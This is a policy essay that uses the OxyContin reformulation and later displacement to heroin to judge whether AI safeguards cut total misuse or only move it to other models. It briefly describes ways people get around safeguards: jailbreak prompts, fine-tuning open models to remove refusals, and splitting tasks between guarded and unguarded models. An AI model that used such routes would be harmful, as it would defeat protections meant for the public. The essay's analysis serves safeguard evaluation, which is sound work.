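# When safeguards on one AI model cut misuse and when they move it to other models: lessons from opioid reformulation

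## The OxyContin reformulation and its parallel in AI

OxyContin is a brand of the opioid painkiller oxycodone, sold as a pill that releases the drug over twelve hours. Purdue Pharma introduced it in 1996, and by 2010 it was bringing in more than $3 billion a year. It had also become one of the most widely misused prescription drugs in the United States. In August 2010 Purdue replaced the pill with a version that was harder to crush, snort or inject, a change researchers call the reformulation. Misuse of OxyContin fell. Heroin deaths started to climb in September 2010, and several teams of economists have since argued that the new pill was the main reason.

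Companies that build AI models now face a similar problem. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, screen what its users type and close the accounts of people who abuse it, but anyone they turn away can try a different model. It is hard to observe whether these safeguards reduce total misuse or only move it to other models. For opioids, researchers could count deaths both from the protected product and from the drugs people took in its place.

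### What changed in the pill, and for whom

OxyContin pills hold a lot of oxycodone because each one has to last twelve hours. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) lists 10 to 80 milligrams per pill, compared with 2.5 to 10 for Percocet, a short-acting pill that also contains oxycodone. Crushing the original OxyContin pill released the whole dose at once, and users could snort the powder or dissolve and inject it. The reformulated pill turned into a gummy substance when crushed, which made it much harder to snort or inject. Patients who swallowed it as prescribed still got the same pain relief.

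The US Food and Drug Administration approved the new pill in April 2010. Purdue stopped shipping the old one on August 5 and began shipping the replacement on August 9, with no public notice and no change in price. As pharmacies used up their stock, the original fell from 7.4 percent of OxyContin prescriptions in January 2011 to 0.6 percent that December.

*Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) reports that in a 2009 federal household survey, an estimated 1.68 million Americans said they had taken OxyContin non-medically in the past year, and 510,000 in the past month. Those counts leave out people who had become dependent while following a doctor's instructions. Misuse also varied widely between states. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) puts the yearly rate at 0.26 percent in Illinois and 1.15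 percent in Rhode Island. This variation later made it possible to measure the effect of the reformulated pill.

A user with the new pills had several options. He could swallow more of them whole. He could try to defeat the coating with recipes from the internet, such as baking, freezing or soaking the pill in solvents, but these took more time than most users would spend. He could look for another brand of opioid. Or he could buy heroin, which had become far easier to get. Its price per pure gram had fallen from over $3,000 in 1981 to under $500 in 2012, and dealers who took orders by telephone were delivering it in suburbs and small towns.

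Users could also quit, but few did. Theodore Cicero and Matthew Ellis, who survey people in drug treatment, asked 153 OxyContin users how they had responded to the reformulation. Alpert and colleagues report that 33 percent had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70 percent of that group, a little under a quarter of the whole sample, had moved to heroin. Only 3 percent had stopped using drugs. The sample is small, and it probably understates quitting because it excludes people who quit without professional help.

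### Overdose deaths after August 2010

*Increases in Heroin Overdose Deaths* covers 28 states with 56 percent of the US population. Between 2010 and 2012, heroin death rates in those states doubled while the death rate from prescription opioids fell by 6.6 percent. The death rate from all drug overdoses rose by 4.3 percent. These raw figures can't establish the cause, because state and federal authorities were also tightening opioid policy in other ways during those years. Heroin deaths also tended to rise where prescription opioid deaths were rising, which is not the pattern expected from a simple swap of one drug for the other.

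Alpert and colleagues dealt with this by comparing states. The whole country changed pills in the same month, so no state could serve as an untouched control, but the change should have mattered more where more people had been misusing OxyContin. They took each state's misuse rate for 2004 to 2009 and estimated

$$Y_{st} = \alpha_s + \gamma_t + \delta_t \times \text{Oxy}_s + \varepsilon_{st}$$

where $Y_{st}$ is the number of heroin deaths per 100,000 people in state $s$ and year $t$, $\alpha_s$ absorbs fixed differences between states, $\gamma_t$ absorbs whatever hit every state in a given year, $\text{Oxy}_s$ is the earlier misuse rate and $\varepsilon_{st}$ is the error. The term that matters is $\delta_t$. It gives the extra deaths in year $t$, relative to 2009, that go with one more percentage point of earlier misuse.

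Before 2010, $\delta_t$ is close to zero. States with high and low OxyContin misuse had nearly identical heroin death rates and trends. The rates diverged after the reformulation. Each additional percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with a 0.8-point fall in OxyContin misuse and 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 by 2013. The ratio is about 3.1 additional heroin deaths per 100,000 for each point by which the new pill cut OxyContin misuse. A full point is a very large difference between states. A more typical difference of one standard deviation in earlier misuse corresponds to 0.57 additional deaths per 100,000, on a baseline of about 1.06.

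To estimate the reformulation's national effect, Alpert and colleagues calculated how heroin deaths would have changed in a state with no OxyContin misuse. The actual heroin death rate rose 101 percent between 2010 and 2013, while their model gives a rise of 21 percent without the reformulation. This is the source of the widely quoted claim that the new pill explains as much as 80 percent of the growth. No state had zero misuse, so the calculation extrapolates beyond the data, and 80 percent is best read as an upper estimate.

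The comparison holds up well against the obvious alternative explanations. In 2010 and 2011, Florida was shutting down its "pill mills", clinics where a patient could see a doctor and leave with the drug, but excluding Florida barely changes the estimate. OxyContin misuse predicted the growth in heroin deaths, while misuse of painkillers in general did not. Alpert and colleagues found no reduction in overdose deaths from all drugs in the first three years, though their estimates are too noisy to rule out a modest decrease or increase.

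Working separately with monthly data, Evans and colleagues tested each month from the start of 2009 to the end of 2011 as a possible turning point and kept the one that fitted best. For heroin deaths, that was September 2010. Oxycodone shipments stopped rising in the third quarter of that year. None of the seven other opioids that the Drug Enforcement Administration tracks shows a significant downward break in that quarter, so the change was specific to oxycodone and heroin.

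They then sorted states by how much oxycodone each had received before the change and by the earlier heroin death rate, a stand-in for how easy heroin was to find. Where both were high, heroin deaths rose fastest, and deaths from heroin and prescription opioids together did not fall. Where oxycodone was common and heroin scarce, the combined death rate grew more slowly after the reformulation. The same safeguard, introduced in the same week, seems to have saved lives in some states and not in others, depending on the supply of the substitute.

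Evans and colleagues conclude that, nationally, a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pill prevented. Their test did not let them reject one-for-one replacement, which is a weaker result than measuring a ratio of one. Most users did not have to switch for this to happen, because those who did faced more than three times the risk of a fatal overdose. By the paper's estimates, about 0.5 percent of heroin users died of an overdose in a given year, compared with 0.15 percent of people who misused pain pills. By the end of 2014, the number of people misusing either drug had most likely fallen, but the number dying had not.

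Some users went to another legal pill first. Graham and colleagues used data that earlier teams lacked, shipments of opioids by brand, which became public through lawsuits against the manufacturers. They followed Opana ER, a long-acting opioid made by Endo that users could still crush. In the eighteen months after the reformulation, its use roughly doubled, and the increase equaled about 41 percent of the fall in OxyContin. The increase nearly matched the fall in Tennessee, West Virginia and Michigan, but equaled only about 3 percent of it in New Hampshire, Maine and Hawaii. Shipments include ordinary prescribing as well as misuse, and Opana ER was already gaining ground in states with high OxyContin use before August 2010, so not all of the growth can be attributed to the reformulation.

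Endo made its own pill, Opana ER, harder to crush in February 2012. Use of Opana ER dropped back to its old level within months, and heroin deaths then rose sharply in the states where it had been popular. Graham and colleagues estimate that without this detour through Opana ER, heroin deaths would have grown by 231 percent between 2009 and 2016, instead of the actual 343 percent. Users could still dissolve and inject the new pill, and the resulting shift to needles contributed to an HIV outbreak in Indiana in 2015.

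These results cover the early years. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2021) extends the comparison between states to 2017 and does not find the later benefits that many people expected as fewer people began misusing OxyContin. In the working-paper version, Powell and Pacula (2020) show that the gap in heroin deaths between more and less exposed states widened until 2016. From 2013, deaths involving synthetic opioids, chiefly illegal fentanyl, showed the same pattern across states. By 2017, a state one standard deviation more exposed to the reformulation had 4.5 more of these deaths per 100,000 people. It also had 1.3 more cocaine deaths per 100,000, though this effect mostly disappears when deaths that also involved a synthetic opioid are excluded. Overdose deaths of all kinds were higher by 4.7 per 100,000.

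Scaled up to the whole country, their estimates give 1.7 additional overdose deaths per 100,000 in 2013, a rise of 14 percent, and 11.6 in 2017, enough to more than double the rate they project without the reformulation. The 2017 figure relies on the same hypothetical country with no OxyContin misuse, seven years after the reformulation, and Powell and Pacula caution that it is an extrapolation. They argue that people who switched from OxyContin to illegal drugs enlarged a market with no quality control, and that dealers met the new demand with fentanyl, at first as a cheap filler in bags of heroin. They also looked for the expected drop in new cases of dependence, but found that first-time admissions for heroin treatment had risen faster in the exposed states.

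Researchers still dispute the size of the effect. In *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, Zhang and Guth conclude from detailed sales records that users moved to generic oxycodone and that the reformulation had no overall impact on opioid or heroin deaths. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* cites work that dates the move to heroin before 2010. The causes of the fentanyl wave are also disputed, since traffickers had reasons to prefer a cheap drug some fifty times as strong as heroin regardless of the reformulation.

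### The same problem in AI models

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, will write almost anything a user asks for, and some users ask for help with crimes, such as writing a fraudulent email or working malware, or making a poison. A product-level safeguard is a protection that a developer builds into one such model or service. How much misuse it can prevent depends first on how people access the model.

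Customers can use a closed model, such as one of Anthropic's Claude models, only by sending requests to machines that the developer or its partners control. The developer can therefore watch for abuse, cut off an account, and change the model for everyone at once. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 2 (2023). Parameters are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves.

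The comparison with OxyContin makes safeguards on open-weight models look more effective than they are, because nobody can recall an open-weight model. Purdue was the only legal maker of OxyContin, so the supply of the old version ran out within about a year after Purdue stopped shipping it. When a developer puts stronger protections into its next open-weight model, everyone who saved a copy of the previous one still has it.

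An unguarded model is an open-weight model that never had refusals or has lost them. Llama 2's chat version came with refusals, but hobbyists soon posted "uncensored" versions, made by training the model further on conversations without refusals.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, such as a request for a recipe for the nerve agent sarin. A filter is a separate program that checks requests and replies. It might, for instance, cut off a reply that begins to explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium. Developers of closed models can use both, and can ban the accounts of people who keep making harmful requests. Filters and bans do little for an open-weight model on someone's own computer, because the owner can leave them out. That leaves tamper resistance, which aims to keep an open-weight model's safeguards working after other people modify it. For example, a developer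 might train a model so that further training on chemical-weapons texts does not restore the knowledge the developer had removed.

Most of the options open to an OxyContin user in the autumn of 2010 have a counterpart in AI misuse. A "jailbreak", a request worded to get past a model's refusals, corresponds to the solvent recipe. A rival company's closed model with looser rules corresponds to Opana ER, but only until that company tightens its rules too. An unguarded model corresponds to heroin, because no legitimate supplier controls it. Once a user switches to one, the first company can no longer see what he asks or close his account. The parallel is imperfect because people who misuse AI are mostly not dependent on it, and the unguarded model may be weaker than the one that refused them, whereas heroin was deadlier than OxyContin.

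Judged by misuse of OxyContin alone, Purdue's reformulation worked. Self-reported misuse fell by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2014, but the deaths appeared in the data for other drugs. An AI developer that counts refused requests and banned accounts is also measuring only its own product, and those counts can improve while total harm stays the same or rises. Anyone judging a safeguard has to determine, preferably in advance, whether it will reduce total harm or only misuse of the product it protects.

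## Define the target: total harm across all tools

A safeguard succeeds if it lowers the total harm people do with all available tools, in one area of misuse and over a stated period. For OxyContin, that total was overdose deaths from all drugs. For a model that can help write malware, it is the damage from all malware, whether attackers used that model, another model or none. A developer's counts of refusals and bans cover only a small part of this total.

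### What refusals and bans leave out

A refusal means that one model did not help on one occasion. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT users whose work seemed to serve the Chinese government's priorities. They asked for short comments insulting the Chinese dissident Li Ying, or "Teacher Li", and the models refused to write personal attacks. But insults are easy to get elsewhere, and OpenAI's count of refusals would be the same whether the users turned to another model, wrote the comments themselves or gave up.

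Bans have a similar gap because they apply to accounts, not people. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user, and the company closed the account after a human review. OpenAI later wrote to a Canadian minister that it had not gone to the police because it had seen no "credible and imminent planning". In February 2026, according to Canadian police, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports about 25 injured. The shooter had also opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after police announced the name, according to Briefly's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. Whether or not ChatGPT played any part in the attack, a tally of bans would count the June closure as a success.

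These counts can improve because of displacement. Suppose fraudsters learn that one company's model refuses to write scam emails and a rival's does not. The first company soon receives fewer harmful requests and closes fewer accounts, just as it would if the fraudsters had stopped committing fraud. Refusal rates on a fixed set of test prompts have a different weakness. The tests involve no users, so a model would score the same whether or not substitutes were available.

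Developers still need these figures to help estimate how many attempts a safeguard stops. They need two more numbers to estimate the harm avoided.

### From attempts stopped to harm avoided

Suppose a safeguard stops $N$ attempts at misuse, and let $h$ be the average expected harm of each attempt on the protected product. For example, if one attempt in a thousand would have ended in a theft of $50,000, then $h$ is $50. If the blocked users had no other tool to use, the safeguard would avoid harm of $N \cdot h$.

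Some of them do have somewhere else to go. The displacement share, $d$, is the fraction of blocked attempts that go ahead with a substitute, which could be another model, a resold account, a ready-made tool or a web search. The severity ratio, $s$, is the average harm of a displaced attempt divided by the harm it would have done on the original product. So $N \cdot d$ attempts go ahead, each doing harm of $s \cdot h$, and

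$$\text{net harm avoided} = Nh - (Nd)(sh) = Nh(1 - ds)$$

If nobody switches, the safeguard avoids the full $N \cdot h$. If $d \cdot s$ equals 1, as when every misuser switches to an equally harmful tool, it avoids nothing, and above 1 it increases total harm. Since $d$ cannot exceed 1, a safeguard can only increase total harm when $s$ is above 1, meaning that the substitute does more harm than the product it replaces. For example, a safeguard that drives a third of misusers to a tool four times as harmful increases total harm, because $d \cdot s$ is 4/3.

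Evans and colleagues found that a heroin death replaced each opioid death prevented, so $d \cdot s$ is about 1 when harm is measured in deaths. Their estimates of the yearly risk of a fatal overdose for users of each drug give an $s$ of about 3.3, so three users in ten moving to heroin would be enough to cancel the benefit. This arithmetic is rough because the two death rates are averages over all users of each drug, and the people who switched may have been unusual. Powell and Pacula later found more overdose deaths in the exposed states, which implies that $d \cdot s$ had risen above 1 by 2017.

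The formula leaves out harm to people who never tried the protected product, such as heroin users who died once fentanyl entered the supply. It also leaves out the loss to legitimate users when a model wrongly refuses them. Anyone who can estimate these effects should subtract them from the result.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a safeguard stops 1,000 attempts, 900 by novices who would each do one unit of harm and 100 by skilled users who would each do ten. In the first case, few novices find a substitute, and those who do get little out of it. In the second case, the substitutes have improved. All the figures in the table are made up to show how the formula behaves.

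| Case | Group | Attempts stopped | $h$ | $d$ | $s$ | Harm without safeguard | Harm with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor substitutes | Novices | 900 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 900 | 54 |
| | Skilled users | 100 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1,000 | 720 |
| | Total | 1,000 | | | | 1,900 | 774 |
| Better substitutes | Novices | 900 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 900 | 540 |
| | Skilled users | 100 | 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 1,000 | 900 |
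| | Total | 1,000 | | | | 1,900 | 1,440 |

With poor substitutes, 270 of the 1,000 attempts go ahead elsewhere, a fall of 73 percent. Harm falls by 59 percent, from 1,900 to 774. It falls less than attempts do because nearly all the skilled users switch, and they would do more than half of the harm despite making only a tenth of the attempts. Three quarters of the reduction in harm comes from stopping novices.

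Averaging across the groups before using the formula overstates the cut in harm. Overall, 27 percent of attempts move, and the displaced attempts do about 72 percent of the harm they would have done on the original product. Putting those two averages into the formula gives an 81 percent cut, but the true cut is 59 percent. The formula treats the attempts that move as if they were as harmful as the ones that don't, and here they are far more harmful. An evaluator has to calculate the harm for each group separately and add up the results.

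In the second case, 60 percent of novices switch and every substitute is as harmful as the original. Harm falls only to 1,440, a cut of 24 percent. The safeguard still stops the same 1,000 attempts, and the developer's own figures would be identical in the two cases. The better substitutes add 666 units of harm, and the developer would need data from outside its own service to notice the increase.

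### What moves the severity ratio

A weaker substitute lowers $s$. If the model a blocked user falls back on makes more mistakes or takes more skill to use, fewer of the displaced attempts succeed. This is the main reason to expect some AI safeguards to do better than the OxyContin reformulation.

The loss of the developer's oversight raises $s$, because the developer of a closed model can still catch abusers and report threats to the police when refusals fail. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists the inability to monitor use among the distinctive properties of open-weight models. Some monitoring is still possible when people run these models on rented computers, because the rental company knows which models its customers use.

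These two effects pull against each other, and they can be put together. Say the substitute is $r$ times as effective as the original product, and that on the original product the developer's monitoring would have cut short a share $m$ of the attempts in question, had the refusals let them through. On an unguarded model, nobody cuts them short. Then

$$s = \frac{r}{1 - m}$$

With invented values of $r = 0.8$ and $m = 0.25$, $s$ is 1.07. The substitute is a fifth less effective, but an attempt with it does slightly more expected harm. If 90 percent of blocked users switch, $d \cdot s$ is 0.96, so the refusals barely reduce total harm.

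Real values of $m$ are hard to find, but some evidence suggests it is often small. In the Tumbler Ridge case, monitoring found the account, but this did not lead to a police report. In computer security, Kapoor and colleagues point out that defenders routinely look for software flaws, so a developer who sees a user doing this cannot easily tell whether to step in. When misuse in areas like this moves to an unguarded model, less protection is lost than it seems.

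A user with an unguarded model faces no account closure, and may make ten attempts for each one that a closed model blocked. Because $d$ counts only blocked attempts that go ahead elsewhere, the extra attempts belong in $s$.

People can also use two models together, for example by giving the harmless-looking parts of a job to a strong guarded model and the rest to a weaker unguarded one. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) discuss this in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. They examine an argument that now appears in several companies' safety rules, that a company can relax a safeguard without adding to total risk once a rival offers an equally capable model with weaker protection. In the terms used here, the argument is that $d \cdot s$ is close to 1. For misuse, Williams and colleagues reply that it holds only if bad actors know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily,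 and gain nothing from combining the two. They rate the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely. Knowledge and ease of switching determine $d$. Combining models makes displaced attempts more harmful, which raises $s$, but it also means that relaxing the guarded model's safeguards would give bad actors something new.

### Marginal risk

Researchers who study open-weight models similarly ask how much a new model adds to the danger, given what people can already do. Kapoor and colleagues define this marginal risk by comparison with closed models and older technology such as web search. They argue that without a comparison, two researchers can look at the same facts and reach opposite conclusions. For example, accurate information about a pandemic virus from an open-weight model is less alarming if the same information is on the public internet. They cite two early studies,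 by Mouton and colleagues and by Patwardhan and colleagues, which found that access to a language model gave no significant advantage over the internet alone in finding information needed for a biological attack. Those results are nearly three years old, and models have improved a great deal since.

Their framework has six steps, which an analyst goes through for one kind of misuse at a time. Their own example is the use of software to make sexual images of real people without their consent:

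1. **Identify the threat**, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it is individuals and online groups who target people they know as well as public figures.
2. **Describe the existing risk without open models.** People had long used Photoshop for this, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced over 100,000 sexualized images of women.
3. **Describe the existing defenses.** Social media platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates the removals.
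4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Users can adapt an open image model to produce images of one particular person, and then people with no expertise can use the adapted version. Journalists have documented several real cases.
5. **Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk.** Some of these models run on a phone, so stopping their spread is not feasible, but action against specially adapted versions is.
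6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** People will go on misusing the models already released, even if later ones have strong safeguards.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the marginal risk is considerable. They reach the opposite conclusion about the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools for it, defenders could use the same models, and there was no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open ones. Models have become far better at finding flaws since that February 2024 assessment, so an analyst would have to go through the steps again.

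Kapoor and colleagues also applied the framework to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Four, on phishing, computer security, disinformation and biological weapons, offered no evidence of marginal risk. In their view, this does not make the studies wrong, but the studies can't show on their own that open models have made society less safe.

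The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, soon used this idea in its 2024 report to the president on open-weight models. Most of the companies and civil society groups that sent in comments supported the approach. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater for open-weight models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines, and greater than the risk from open-weight models already in circulation. NTIA admits that few risks can be tested against all three conditions, because researchers mostly study models that developers have already released. Evidence that would justify holding a model back may therefore come only after its release.

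The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that openness should be judged by marginal risk. But according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools, and a comparison on the day of release cannot settle how much harm will follow, because users keep modifying the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the difference in risk between open and closed models as unclear.

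### Releasing a model and guarding one

The marginal risk of releasing a model and the marginal benefit of guarding it are easy to confuse, because both depend on the substitutes. They answer different questions. Marginal risk compares a world with the model to a world without it. The benefit of a safeguard compares the model with the safeguard to the same model without it, and $Nh(1 - ds)$ measures that. If $R$ stands for total harm in each situation, then

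$$R_{\text{unguarded}} - R_{\text{no release}} = (R_{\text{unguarded}} - R_{\text{guarded}}) + (R_{\text{guarded}} - R_{\text{no release}})$$

The left side is the marginal risk of releasing the model with no protection. The right side contains the benefit of protecting the model and the marginal risk that remains afterwards.

Safeguards can remove much of the risk from a capable closed model but may remove hardly any from an equally capable open-weight model, because the best substitute for the guarded version is the same model with its refusals removed. Releasing the open-weight model might add 100 units of harm without safeguards and 90 with them. A large marginal risk is therefore no evidence that a safeguard will help, though it may be a reason not to release the model at all.

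The reverse also happens, as with the sexual images. Open image models added a great deal of risk when they came out. Because those models still work, a developer who guards its next image model will prevent little of this abuse. The benefit is small because earlier releases did so much damage, so it doesn't show that the problem is small.

An open-weight release can also change how much the safeguards on other models reduce total harm. In the worked example, better substitutes raised total harm from 774 to 1,440 without any change in the guarded model. If a single open-weight release had caused that improvement, those 666 units would be part of its marginal risk, and its developer should count them before releasing it. Kapoor and colleagues' framework can include this harm, but they note that it is not a complete guide to release decisions, since it provides no way to weigh risks against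 benefits and covers only the kinds of misuse people have thought of.

### When the baseline moves

Critics of marginal risk object that it lets danger build up unnoticed. Suppose a company will release any model that adds no more than 5 percent to existing harm, and it compares each model with the ones already available. Twelve releases at the limit would raise harm by 80 percent, even though each one passed. If the company instead released twice as often in steps of 2.5 percent, each release would look safer, but harm would rise by about the same amount over the same period.

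*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point and adds that the effect grows with the number of developers, so ten companies that each add 1 percent in a month together add about 10 percent. The post compares AI developers to a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses carelessly, which nobody would excuse just because another laboratory did the same. NTIA endorses marginal risk but also warns that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to release an unsafe open model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open-weight release by the last one a slippery slope.

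A commenter on the LessWrong post defended the idea that one developer can add little to the total risk. The commenter imagined three developers, each 80 percent likely to build an AI able to kill everyone and each only 10 percent likely to make it safe, where the first to build one decides the outcome. The chance of disaster is 89.28 percent. With two developers it is 86.4 percent, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points. The example concerns an AI that acts on its own, but the same arithmetic applies to misuse. It also supports the critics, because the three developers are interchangeable. Any of them could truthfully say that its own withdrawal would barely lower the risk, yet together they are responsible for all of it.

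How much risk a model appears to add depends heavily on the baseline. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts how OpenAI assessed its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. On a test of practical know-how and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons, it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open-weight models already available from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, so gpt-oss-120b added very little to what those models already offered. But the best models on the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert human performance, so any of them would probably have added a lot to what a novice could do with a search engine.

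*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* names these two comparisons. A pre-AI baseline is a world with, say, only the technology of 2023, and a post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which one they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports a similar mixture of baselines and warns that total risk could rise undetected across the industry.

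The best reply to the objection accepts the arithmetic but uses the two baselines for different purposes. A developer deciding whether to add or keep a safeguard needs to compare what will happen with it and without it, and both outcomes depend on the substitutes available now. Using the tools of 2023 would give a $d$ and an $s$ that no longer describe anyone's options. To find out whether total harm has become unacceptable, the developer needs a fixed baseline. Both figures are necessary because a safeguard may be nearly useless on its own even when total harm is intolerable. The right response then is some other measure, or a refusal to release the next model.

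Some work already estimates the total harm added by AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models attacks such as ransomware against small businesses, first assuming that AI gives attackers no significant help and then assuming that every attacker in the scenario makes full use of it. The difference covers AI as a whole, so the baseline stays the same when another model is released. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating such increases in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. This also partly addresses the problem of risk growing in small steps, because a company that has to report added deaths or losses since a fixed year gains nothing by dividing the increase among more releases.

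Fixed baselines also have drawbacks. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, lists several. Threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, so a comparison with 2023 mixes those changes with the effect of the models. A company that holds itself to an old standard may also fall behind rivals that don't, and may be unable to keep to that standard without binding industry-wide rules. Still, companies can use a fixed baseline in practice. When the Forum published its report, Anthropic was using a 2023 baseline in its first assessment of a model's risk before safeguards.

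No choice of baseline can remove the excuse that everybody else is doing it, because $d$ depends partly on what other developers decide. Suppose two closed models each receive 100 misuse attempts, every attempt does one unit of harm, and no other tool is available. If the first developer adds a perfect safeguard, 90 of its 100 misusers move to the second model, and total harm falls only from 200 to 190. Either developer, acting alone, might reasonably doubt that the safeguard is worth adding. But if both add it, harm falls to zero. An agreement to act together works only while the companies control every good substitute. Once an unguarded model of equal ability can be downloaded, misusers can move to that instead.

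## Set a first estimate from other cases of blocked access

An evaluator needs a first estimate of the displacement share, $d$, before any data on a new safeguard are available. When gas suppliers, governments and police have blocked access to means of harm other than opioids, some people have switched and many have not. Opioids are an extreme case, and an estimate based on the OxyContin reformulation alone would imply that switching cancels the whole benefit of a safeguard.

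### Coal gas in England and Wales

In the 1950s, many British homes used gas made from coal, which contained enough carbon monoxide to kill. This gas accounted for half of all suicides in England and Wales in 1958. Suppliers then gradually removed the carbon monoxide. *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that annual suicides fell 35 percent, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides were still increasing in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40 percent of the deaths in 1963 and almost none in 1975.

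Lester also gives Clark and Mayhew's counts for 1958 and 1977 in *Controlling Crime Facilitators*. Comparing the four years shows what happened to the other methods. The split for 1963 is approximate because it comes from the 40 percent figure.

| Year | Suicides by gas | By all other methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 2,637 | 2,661 | 5,298 |
| 1963 | about 2,290 | about 3,430 | 5,714 |
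| 1975 | almost none | about 3,690 | 3,693 |
| 1977 | 8 | 3,936 | 3,944 |

Between 1958 and 1977, gas suicides fell by 2,629 and suicides by other methods rose by 1,275. If displacement caused that whole rise, $d \cdot s$ was about 0.5, measured in deaths. Between 1963 and 1975, suicides by other methods rose by only about 260, which gives a $d \cdot s$ of about 0.1. The estimates differ this much because suicides by other methods rose by about 770 between 1958 and 1963, while gas suicides fell by only about 350. Displacement can't explain most of that early rise, so the lower estimate is probably more accurate. Neither estimate accounts for how many people would have died if the gas had stayed poisonous.

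Suicides by other methods could also have risen without anyone switching, because unemployment went up in Britain between 1962 and 1971. *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* (Kreitman and Platt) found a correlation of 0.88 between unemployment and suicide by methods other than gas from 1955 to 1980. Still, some people probably did switch. *The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) found that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group, but that suicides by other methods increased, markedly in some groups. *Method Availability and the Prevention of Suicide* (Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel) found that a rise in drug overdose deaths offset part of the benefit among women and younger men.

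*Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviews 62 studies from 26 countries on restricting poisons of all kinds. Deaths from the restricted poison usually fell without an equivalent shift to other methods. After Sri Lanka banned several pesticides, pesticide suicides fell by 4.3 per 100,000 people between 2011 and 2015, and suicides by all methods fell by almost as much, 4.0 per 100,000.

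Yet their tables also show total suicides rising by 31 percent in the Netherlands and 34 percent in Belgium after the gas became safe. In Belgium, displacement can explain very little of the increase, because gas suicides fell by 0.6 per 100,000 while suicides by other methods rose by 5.9. The Dutch increase is harder to interpret. Clark and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, argued that a suicide rate already on the rise had hidden the effect of the safer gas, but Lester's regression analysis for the Netherlands found signs that people switched methods.

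So few people may have changed method because, according to *Controlling Access to Suicide Means*, a suicidal crisis is usually short and people tend to prefer one particular method. Someone who can't use that method may get through the crisis before settling on another. Those who do switch may choose a less lethal method and survive, which lowers $s$ as well as $d$. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* makes the similar point that the effect of switching depends on how lethal each method is and how firmly the person intends to die.

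### When crime moves and when it stops

Criminologists have studied the same question for decades, because critics have long said that police patrols, locks and cameras only move crime elsewhere. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means making a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding. Crime appeared to move in 26 percent of the 574 checks for side effects in these evaluations. In 27 percent, places or targets outside the scheme improved too, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Where crime did move, the increase was on average smaller than the reduction the scheme had achieved.

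These percentages are rougher than they look. According to the US Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes the underlying evaluations, two reviewers judged whether each check showed evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, a much weaker standard than proof that the same offenders had moved.

Later reviews mostly agree. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) collected 65 studies of extra policing at the small places where crime concentrates. Of 78 tests in those studies, 62 found noteworthy reductions in crime, and nearby areas were more likely to improve than to get worse. *Crime, place, policy, and politics* (Abt, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) covered 17 systematic reviews of work on high-crime places, including the 2019 review, and concluded that such programs do not push much crime into the surrounding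 area. Some of the 17 reviews draw on the same studies, so they are not 17 independent sources of evidence.

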